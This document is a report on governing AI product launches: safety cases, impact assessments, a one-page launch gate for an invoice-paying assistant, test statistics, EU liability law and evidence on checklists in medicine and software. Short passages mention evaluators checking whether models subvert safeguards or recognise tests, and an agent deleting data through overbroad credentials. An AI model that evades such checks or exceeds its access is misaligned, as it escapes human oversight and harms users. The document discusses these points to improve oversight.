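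Zunger also suggests imagining a room full of inexperienced new hires doing the AI's work. Few owners would let a new bookkeeper spend $40,000 on the first day without a second signature, so the invoice assistant shouldn't be able to either. His advice doesn't cover what happens when the reviewer isn't satisfied.

The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires a team to write an impact assessment covering the system's intended uses, the people it could affect, and the harm that failure or misuse could cause. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, when a refusal wastes little work. The team updates it at least once a year and before each new stage of release. But a team can describe a harm thoroughly without showing that it is small enough to accept.

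The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, organises risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (understand the setting and the risks), measure, and manage. Managing includes deciding whether development or release should go ahead. The framework is voluntary and does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so a company that adopts it still has to set its own limit and name the person who can refuse a launch.

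A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives almost the same definition. The setting is part of the claim, so a case for an assistant that serves dental practices would not cover the same software in a hospital.

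A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "A fault will not cost any client more than $2,000 in a day." Smaller claims support it: each firm has its own credential, the bank enforces the cap, and only the owner can lift it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and a reader can challenge the evidence or the step from one claim to the next. If the bank applies the cap only on working days, the argument fails, even if the rest of it is sound.

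Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for much longer than AI has, but the method can fail there too. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

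OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 include a safeguard against that mistake. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors.

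*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜, reports that OpenAI requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

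| Form | What the team must produce | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | A list of possible failures and a plan for each | Left to the company |
| Microsoft's impact assessment | Intended uses, people affected and possible harms | Reviewers, before development starts |
| NIST framework | A process for finding, measuring and managing risks | Whoever the organisation names |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use | A regulator in some industries, but usually the company itself in AI |
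| OpenAI's training guidelines | A safety case, a dissent report and a reply to it | Each senior leader who reviews the case |

OpenAI has also built this requirement into its software. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room, OpenAI's central stopping system, gives each job an identification number. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces no output if it may not. A researcher in a hurry therefore can't skip the safety case, though an approved case can still be wrong.

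The vetoes have two weaknesses. Only OpenAI executives hold them, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group could make recommendations about releases, but management made the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In November 2026, OpenAI said a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before its public release.

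Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is testing part of the argument. Mowshowitz lists four claims it is assessing, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards and that a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to do so. An evaluator can more easily disprove specific claims like these than a general assurance that a model is safe.

### A one-page gate for the invoice assistant

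A team of nine can fit the main parts of a safety case on one page, though it can't maintain one like an aircraft maker's. This launch gate applies once the builder has adopted the limits it worked out under the four questions, and before the redesigned assistant pays any client's invoices.

| Question | Claim | Evidence required | Pass condition | Who can refuse | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
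| Can we contain it? | Unless an owner lifts the cap, a fault costs a firm at most $2,000 a day, and all firms at most $72,000 before staff stop it | The bank's record of its limits, and three staged faults on test accounts without warning to staff | The bank refuses every payment over a limit, and staff stop each fault within 15 minutes | The engineer on call | A change to a limit or credential, or a real fault that lasts longer than 15 minutes |
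| Is it safe by design? | The assistant cannot add or change a payee, and pays fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000 wrongly | The bank's list of permitted commands, 200 attempts to pay new payees, and 3,000 test invoices | No such command exists, all 200 attempts fail, and no test invoice is paid wrongly | A tester from outside the payments team | A new model, tool or bank connection, or three wrong payments in a day |
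| How could others abuse it? | Nobody but the owner can lift the cap, and the assistant does not search employees' private messages | A hired tester spends two days with an employee's account | The tester fails to do either | The hired tester | A new feature, or a fraud of a kind that is not on the list |
| Which limits bind us? | The builder cannot loosen a safety limit alone | Signed agreements with the bank, the clients and the accountant, and a founder's test request to raise a cap | The bank turns the founder down, and all the agreements are in force | The outside accountant | A sale of the company, or less than three months' cash |

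The builder should write down the pass conditions before anyone runs a test. Otherwise a team that sees one wrong payment in 3,000 will find a reason not to count that invoice. The release software should require all four approvals before it sends a new version to clients, so that a missing approval blocks the release just as a refusal would.

Four people can refuse the launch. Two of them work for the builder and may lose their jobs if it runs out of money. The other two don't depend on the launch, provided the builder pays them the same whatever they decide. The person who promised investors a launch date can't be one of the four.

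Vetoes also stop good releases. If each of the four veto holders wrongly refuses one time in ten, independently of the others, a safe release gets through only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. The builder can reduce wrongful refusals by requiring anyone who refuses to name the pass condition that failed. Someone with a serious worry that the pass conditions don't cover could delay the launch once, for a week, while the team looks into it.

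If an event reopens a decision after launch, the builder should stop adding clients and have the assistant prepare payments for owners to make themselves. This is inconvenient enough to make the builder resolve the issue quickly, but clients keep access to their money. The cash trigger will be unpopular because it adds work when the founders are most worried, but that is also when they are most likely to loosen a limit.

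### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 test invoices without a single wrong payment. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest error rate still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, because a product with a higher error rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

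The invoice assistant pays about 1,000 invoices a day, and the clean test can't rule out an error rate as high as 1 in 1,000. That would mean one wrong payment a day, or about $15,000 a month at $500 each, which is a third of the builder's revenue. The true rate may be far lower, but the builder would need 30,000 tests without an error to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the team keeps repeating the test until it gets one. Suppose the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, and the team repeats the whole test with fresh invoices whenever it fails. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so the team has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts without improving anything. The builder should record every attempt, and the person who can refuse the launch should see all of them.

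The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A team short of time might make 3,000 invoices by changing the names and amounts in 30 templates. If the assistant's errors depend on the layout, the team has in effect run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is nearly 1 in 10. Real invoices include photographs of crumpled paper, credit notes that look like bills, and a supplier's second reminder for something the client has already paid. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model's developer may replace it a month after the test.

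Zunger recommends large libraries of test cases that include confused users and attackers as well as intended uses. This is good advice, but an error rate doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed, because attackers don't choose invoices at random and will reuse any fake that works.

The builder could get more realistic tests by letting the assistant prepare payments for 50 firms while their owners still pay by hand. At 60 invoices each, that gives 3,000 real invoices a month, and every difference between the assistant's payment and the owner's is worth examining. After launch, the builder can follow Zunger's advice to send a random sample of decisions to more than one reviewer. Rechecking 5% of payments would cover 1,500 a month and probably catch a bad model update sooner than another round of artificial tests.

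The bank's connection has no command for adding a payee, so the 200 attempts to pay a new payee only need to confirm that the builder set up the right connection. Removing the hazard this way makes the product much easier to test, because 200 attempts on their own would only give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 67, which is far too high for a payment system.

### When the answers conflict

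Watching for misuse can conflict with collecting less data. To notice an owner who searches for an employee's illness, the builder has to record what owners ask. Those records contain the same private information, and a later owner of the builder's company could sell them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping its agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. That makes sense for a laboratory investigating its own models, but in the invoice assistant it would preserve sick notes that the builder has promised to delete.

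The builder can keep different records for different lengths of time. For each payment, it permanently stores the payee, amount, time and approver. It deletes the text of questions and emails after 30 days, and keeps only a count of blocked searches. Some investigations will be harder, because a client may not notice a double bill until the end of the quarter, and by then the text will be gone. But the client will still have the original email in its own mailbox.

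**Emergency changes and outside consent.** The builder can tighten a limit immediately but must wait up to 30 days to loosen one if the accountant objects. Suppose that on the last day of the month a faulty update makes the fraud filter block every payment for 200 firms. The quickest fix is to switch off the filter, but that loosens a safety limit. Waiting 30 days to restore payments would be absurd, but if the founders could skip the wait by calling something an emergency, they would soon do so for ordinary complaints.

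In this case the builder may not need an exception, because owners can still pay through the bank's website. Where there is no alternative, the accountant could agree in advance to temporary changes that expire after 72 hours, with a maximum of two a year and immediate notice to clients. During those three days, doubling the ceiling on payments across all clients would raise the possible 15-minute loss from $72,000 to $144,000. The builder should calculate that figure before it needs the exception. The temporary changes should not affect the bank's limits.

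**Openness and withdrawal.** Suppose the builder trains its own fraud filter and considers publishing the weights. Researchers could find its mistakes, and other small companies could use it. But criminals could also run it privately and try thousands of fake invoices until one passed, and the builder could not recall the file. If the builder instead invites a few researchers to test the filter on its servers and publish what they find, it can still withdraw the filter. Fewer people would examine it, and the builder would choose them, so their approval would be weaker evidence than open scrutiny. This is probably still the better choice for a filter that protects other people's money, and the builder can publish the gate itself and its test results without the same risk.

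### The EU's new liability rules

A builder that makes a bad launch decision may have to pay for the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. It also treats software as a product, and The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says this includes cloud services and AI systems. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says that, under a correction to the original text, the directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026.

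EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late in preparing. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June, ten had published draft laws and only Hungary had adopted one. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that the Irish government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone, although judges should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

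The directive would do little for the invoice assistant's clients, even if the builder sold its product in the EU. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under it. The damage it covers includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work, so money sent to the wrong account probably doesn't count. These clients would have to rely mainly on their contracts, and the European Union's *Directive* (2024) leaves contract claims to national law. The directive matters much more to the maker of a companion chatbot, whose teenage users could suffer psychological harm.

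Covered builders remain responsible for their products after launch. Matheson explains that a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. According to The Legal 500, a builder can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, and its liability is not reduced because a hacker exploited the flaw. A substantial update can also bring an older product under the new rules, according to Mondaq. AI products change often, so few builders that launched before December will stay outside those rules for long.

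Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, though a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable. The exemption protects volunteers and researchers, but people who publish a model that nobody can withdraw may therefore face less liability than a company that could switch its product off.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether software should count as a product, and expects to report late in 2027.

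The directive also affects what a builder writes down. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. Dated results from a launch gate would help a careful builder defend itself, but they could also show a court that a builder knew about a danger and launched anyway, so some lawyers may advise clients to write less.

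That advice is risky, because a company without records has little evidence to rebut the presumption. Most claims expire ten years after a product reaches the market, or after 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear, so a builder covered by the directive should keep its gate results for at least ten years. The results contain no client emails, so keeping them does not conflict with the promise to delete old messages.

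## Do checklists work in medicine?

The one-page gate for the invoice assistant is a checklist that gives four people a veto. Nobody appears to have measured whether such a checklist reduces harm from AI products. Medical researchers have measured how checklists affect deaths and complications, sometimes with random assignment, and their results range from deaths falling by almost half to no difference.

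### Eight hospitals and 19 items

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist for surgery in 2008. A surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team checks for allergies at the first pause and counts needles and sponges at the last.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff completed all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked for 34.2% of patients beforehand and 56.7% afterwards.

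Results from individual hospitals make the checklist's effect harder to explain. In one hospital, no patient received all six steps in either period, yet the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The drop in infections would account for the whole improvement. But in another hospital, staff already completed all six steps for 94% of patients and continued to do so, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something other than those steps must have caused the drop, such as the new team briefings, staff knowing that researchers were watching, or luck.

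At three of the hospitals, the checklist also led staff to give antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. This change in how the hospitals worked may matter more than a reminder.

### Reported use in Ontario

The WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and health systems adopted it quickly. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations over three months before and three months after each hospital adopted one, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain either change.

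The study was large enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the 2009 study. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion, Ontario would have had about 400 deaths in the second period instead of about 690. A smaller benefit is still possible, since the results are consistent with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher. Ontario also had less room to improve. In the 2009 study, deaths did not fall by a statistically significant amount at hospitals in rich countries either.

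Another explanation is that staff did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but their own staff, often a nurse in the operating room, judged whether each list was complete. Leape, a Harvard specialist who wrote an editorial on the study, thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations after it became mandatory.

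Deaths at the Dutch hospital fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. Staff may skip items when a patient is bleeding heavily, and such patients are more likely to die with or without a checklist, so requiring completion at every hospital might prevent fewer deaths than this result suggests. An AI builder who compares launches that had a full review with launches that skipped it could likewise overestimate the benefit of reviews, if teams skip them mainly when a project is already in trouble.

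### A staggered introduction in Norway

The Ontario study and the eight-hospital study both compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so any improvement could have come from better drugs, new staff or anything else that arrived around the same time. Surgical results also tend to improve over the years anyway. Haynes and colleagues tried to limit this problem by finishing their study within a year.

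A stepped-wedge trial deals with it better. Every group starts without the checklist, then the groups adopt it one after another in random order, so researchers can compare groups with and without it at the same point in time. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran one in 2009 and 2010 with five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*.

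Before staff began using the checklist, 19.9% of 2,212 operations led to a complication. Afterwards, 12.4% of 3,083 operations did. The rate was 11.5% when staff used all three parts of the checklist, but 12.4% is the fairer figure because it includes operations in which they skipped some or all of it. Patients also went home almost a day sooner on average. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could be due to chance.

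This is the best evidence that the surgical checklist itself prevents complications, though five specialties are very few groups to randomise. The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33% of the total before the switch to 55% after it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the type of surgery, the date and how ill the patients were, and still found the odds of a complication about twice as high without the checklist.

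### Better care without fewer deaths

Two larger trials randomly assigned whole hospitals or wards, rather than individual patients, to use the checklist or carry on as usual. With this design, called cluster randomisation, nurses do not have to follow the checklist for one patient and ignore it for the next.

In *Effect of a quality improvement intervention with daily round checklists* (2016), Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues assigned 59 Brazilian intensive care units to a daily checklist and 59 to their usual routine. Staff in the checklist units also set goals for each patient and prompted doctors about 11 aspects of care. Among the trial's 6,761 patients, 32.9% of those in the checklist units died in hospital, compared with 34.8% of those in the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for how ill patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate.

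The researchers also looked at 20 other measures, and six improved. About one of the 20 would be expected to improve by chance, so the checklist probably did change something. Four of the six concerned what staff did, such as avoiding heavy sedation, and two concerned how staff felt about teamwork and safety. Infections did not fall. The Hospitalist suggests that six months may have been too short and points out that the units had only limited success in changing their care.

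The BetterBirth trial in India did change care substantially. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for the programme. Staff at the chosen facilities received a checklist of 28 practices and regular visits from a coach over eight months. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had helped lead the 2009 study, also worked on this one.

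After two months, observers saw coached staff perform 73% of the measured practices, compared with 42% in the other facilities. However, among 157,689 women, 15.1% of births in the coached facilities involved a stillbirth, a death within a week, or a serious complication for the mother, almost the same as the 15.3% elsewhere. Mothers reported many of the complications themselves, which could hide a small benefit, but the trial found no difference in deaths either.

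Process measures improved by 31 percentage points, but the outcome measure hardly moved. A manager who looked only at the practices would have missed this and called the programme a success. Outcomes may have stayed flat because staff checked blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. Hand hygiene improved, but staff still practised it at only 35% of births. The programme provided no clinical training, money or medicines, so a midwife who followed the list and found a problem might have had no means of treating it. The invoice assistant's builder could make the same mistake by having it flag every suspicious payment when nobody has time to phone the supplier.

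The improvement in care also faded. Four months after the coaching ended, staff performed 62% of the practices, and their use of the checklist when a woman arrived had dropped from 57% of births to 17%. More coaching may not solve the problem. *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020) found that facilities with more frequent coaching followed more of the practices but had no better results for mothers or babies.

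Semrau and colleagues reject the idea that the practices are pointless, since other research supports each one. They are probably right, but their trial is a strong reason not to assume that doing several useful steps more often will measurably reduce harm.

### What pooled results add

Combining studies in a meta-analysis gives a more precise average, but it can't remove a bias that most of the studies share. An early meta-analysis, cited by Urbach and colleagues, combined three before-and-after studies and estimated that surgical checklists reduced the risk of death by 43%. *The Surgical Safety Checklist and Patient Outcomes After Surgery* (Tom Abbott and colleagues, 2018) pooled 11 studies with about 453,000 patients and found 25% lower odds of death. The second estimate is more credible because it draws on far more patients, but most of the studies were not randomised and their results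 varied widely.

Later reviews have had little better evidence. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, none of them randomised. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that adverse events after surgery did not improve consistently. In one American study it includes, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%. The review also describes a randomised trial of 700 patients in India in which fewer patients died with the checklist, so the randomised evidence on surgical deaths is not entirely negative.

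Selective publication probably makes checklists' average effect look better than it is. In Ontario, complications fell significantly in six hospitals and rose significantly in three. If only the six had published their results, readers would not have known that the checklist made no clear difference across the province. Companies' accounts of how a review process made their AI product safer are subject to the same selection.

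### Training and the power to stop

Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large effects had either added extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered care from before surgery until the patient went home. Ontario did not require formal team training. That can only partly explain its result, since 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist.

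The authority to halt a procedure may matter as much. *Effect of a quality improvement intervention with daily round checklists* (2017), a commentary on the US government's patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, contrasts the Brazilian trial with Michigan's Keystone programme. Keystone nearly eliminated bloodstream infections caused by catheters placed in large veins in intensive care. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes the five steps the programme promoted, including hand washing and cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant. If a doctor skipped a step, a colleague was to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. Each unit also received regular reports of its infection rate.

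Keystone had no comparison group, and nobody can separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the right to stop a doctor. A builder that copies a checklist but gives nobody the right to stop a launch may therefore leave out the part that worked. The launch gate for the invoice assistant includes both a checklist and that right, and their effects would be just as hard to separate.

### Which of the four questions suit a checklist?

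In the successful programmes, experts already knew which steps prevented harm, the list was fairly short, and staff used it at a fixed moment and soon learned how they were doing. When it announced the 2009 results, the Harvard School of Public Health said that checklists need careful testing in the real world.

These conditions do not guarantee success. BetterBirth had proven practices, fixed pauses and rapid feedback, and it still failed to reduce harm. Nobody has tested the conditions one at a time, and the case for a short list is the weakest because a much longer one had good results. The conditions are still a sensible way to decide which parts of an AI launch belong on a checklist.

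| Question | Are the steps known? | Can the list be short? | Is there a fixed moment? | Is feedback quick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we contain it? | Mostly: caps, separate credentials, backups | Yes | Before each release or new permission | Yes, a staged fault takes minutes |
| Is it safe by design? | Only once the team has chosen a design | Yes, for confirming the design | The main choices come long before launch | Yes for a removed command, no for rare errors |
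| How could others abuse it? | Only for familiar abuses | It grows with each new attack | Before launch, but attackers keep adapting | Often slow, because victims may not know whom to tell |
| Which limits bind us? | Partly: signatures are easy to check, but choosing the limits takes judgement | Yes | Before launch, a sale or a funding round | Slow, since a limit may go untested for years |

Containment questions suit checklists best. A good example is "Are the backups stored where the agent's credentials cannot delete them, and has someone restored one this month?" The right answer is known in advance, a person can check it in an hour, and a failed restoration reveals the problem immediately. The natural time to ask is before an agent receives a new access token. At PocketOS, this check could have exposed both the token's excessive permissions and the lack of a recent usable backup.

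"Have we considered who might abuse the product?" is a bad checklist item, because a tired team can honestly tick "yes" after two minutes. Like the students who used STRIDE, the team may not notice how much it has missed. The invoice assistant's team worked through how its own product operated and found that an employee could approve payments from a shared mailbox, a risk it would not have found from any list.

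The surgical checklist does include some open questions. Before the first incision, the surgeon describes the critical or unexpected steps ahead, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their concerns. These items make people talk while there is still time to change the plan. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how well teams followed these items, so we don't know how much the items contributed to the results.

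A builder could use open questions in the same way. At the invoice assistant's launch meeting, each person would name one way the latest change could help a thief, and someone would write down each answer and what the team did about it. With nine people, this would take about ten minutes. It cannot replace an afternoon spent on misuse cases, but it might show that the team skipped that work.

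## Do checklists and reviews work in software and AI?

Medical researchers could count deaths and complications, but researchers who study software and AI have mostly measured things that are easier to observe, such as what developers say they would do, what they write in a document, or whether a company published one.

### What developers say they would do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, has a code of ethics "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers showed about half of them, chosen at random, a short version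 of the code with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, many based on dilemmas developers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one scenario, a developer could copy work data onto a personal hard drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests.

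The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the diesel scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at the code didn't change the result.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to about 16% in the share making the worse choice, but not a fall from 40% to 30%. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal, not with no guidance. It also measured what people said they would do in invented situations. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*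 (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites it among studies that support the idea that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, but this experiment can't establish that. Several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect.

After the questionnaire, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so the story may not have caused the difference. But a builder can easily test whether such stories help by starting a launch meeting with an account of a similar product that failed. The PocketOS deletion would suit a team whose agent holds access tokens.

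### Compulsory methods in real projects

A compulsory method requires people to do more than remember the principles in a code of ethics. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, followed five student teams in Finland who spent ten weeks designing futuristic products. Every team had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for reviewing a problem, comparing possible solutions and their effects on others, and defending the chosen solution.

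The teams disliked the RESOLVEDD method, and none wanted to keep using it after the course. One team said "we only remembered it was there when we had already designed something". The same team had useful conversations about ethics first and then forced the results into the method to meet the requirement.

It still had some benefits. The teams left a written record of their decisions and reasons, and they discussed issues such as job losses and misuse. One team changed its design, though only on paper, so that its product, a kind of vehicle, would recognise its registered owner's body and nobody else could use it.

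Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they had no comparison teams working without the method and relied on group interviews after the course. They also conclude that commitment disappears once outside pressure ends. This is likely, given what the students said, but nobody followed the students into later projects.

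Formal requirements made a difference in companies too. In the three healthcare projects where Vakkuri and colleagues found no measures against misuse, developers generally agreed that people should be able to understand how the systems worked. Only one team pursued this, and it was formally required to. In interviews at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), every respondent called ethics useful but said that their company's AI development practices did not take it into account.

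One of the five companies worked on medical software, which is strictly regulated. The researchers concluded that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. But the company's developer said the rules were so clear that the team thought about ethics even less. A requirement can evidently get people to do what it covers while discouraging them from looking beyond it. So whoever writes the invoice assistant's launch gate can't assume that anyone else is looking for dangers it leaves out.

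In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio, Luke Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Work on fairness often depended on a few committed individuals with little formal support. Practitioners feared that a checklist would become a box-ticking exercise. They wanted one that fitted their team's existing work, started discussions and gave those individuals some backing from the organisation.

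These hopes and fears come from people who know how their companies work, but the research did not test them by following the finished checklist through a series of products.

### Reviews that control money or publication

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review. Its board examined proposals to a large AI funding programme and could delay a project's funding. Most AI projects had not been reviewed before, because US ethics boards for research on people don't normally consider the long-term effects of research on society.

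The process had four stages:

1. Researchers submitted a short statement with their grant application. It described the main risks to society, the principles they would follow to reduce them, and how the research design put those principles into practice.
2. The funding programme judged the scientific merit of the applications as usual and passed on those it wanted to fund.
3. A panel from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology commented on the statements and, where necessary, asked for changes.
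4. The panel made a recommendation, and the programme released the money.

Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an AI system meant to keep students from dropping out, which might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep rather than those most at risk. The researchers could bring in a specialist on marginalised learners and test whether the system worked for different groups. They can make both changes easily before collecting any data.

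The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for at least one more round of work on all the large grants and 29% of the small ones. Afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Most small projects needed no further round, so some of the influence probably came from writing the statement.

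This is better evidence than a questionnaire about imaginary dilemmas, because the projects were real. But the researchers judged the influence themselves, and "influenced" could mean a new collaborator or one extra paragraph. The study had no comparison group of similar projects without a review, and the results don't show whether researchers kept to their revised plans after they were funded. The panel could also only recommend refusing funding, because the programme made the final decision.

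A much larger study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026), examined what people do once a reviewer no longer has any power over them. It covered nearly 48,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference whose reviewers can flag papers for ethical concerns. Of these, 2,498 were flagged, and 1,857 of the flagged papers were later rejected or withdrawn. The researchers traced 446 of those to a later public version and compared it with the original submission.

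| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that addressed the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The procedures, the methods or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes to procedures included asking people for consent and restricting access to data, while changes to methods included new safety evaluations. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the later version, so a new set of reviewers might never learn of the original concern.

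The 17% could be too high as a measure of the flags' influence, because some authors would have made the same changes anyway. Nobody can say how many without a comparison with unflagged papers. The figure could also be too low, because the study missed authors who abandoned a project over a flag and did not cover accepted papers, whose authors may have had to make changes before publication. In 6 of the 25 cases, the relevant safeguard already existed, so an unchanged paper does not always mean that its authors ignored a valid concern.

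The two figures can't be compared directly, because 58% is the share of researchers who reported an influence and 17% is the share of papers with a visible change. Timing may still matter a great deal. Stanford's panel commented before the work began, while the researchers were waiting for money, whereas ICLR's reviewers usually saw finished work and their influence ended with the decision. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they submit a paper elsewhere. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent would be to show each new tester the objections from earlier launches and what the builder did about them.

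### Documents and audits

Many rules require only a document, and writing one doesn't oblige anyone to change a product. Incentives also affect what people write. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that research funders often ask applicants about the impact of their work, but frame the question in terms of public benefit and the needs of society. Applicants who want funding therefore have little reason to describe possible harms frankly.

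In 2020, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their research, then replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance and the right incentives. Nishi and colleagues note that earlier research on these statements found wide variation in how authors discussed harms. Those studies analysed what authors wrote, so they can't show whether writing it changed anyone's research.

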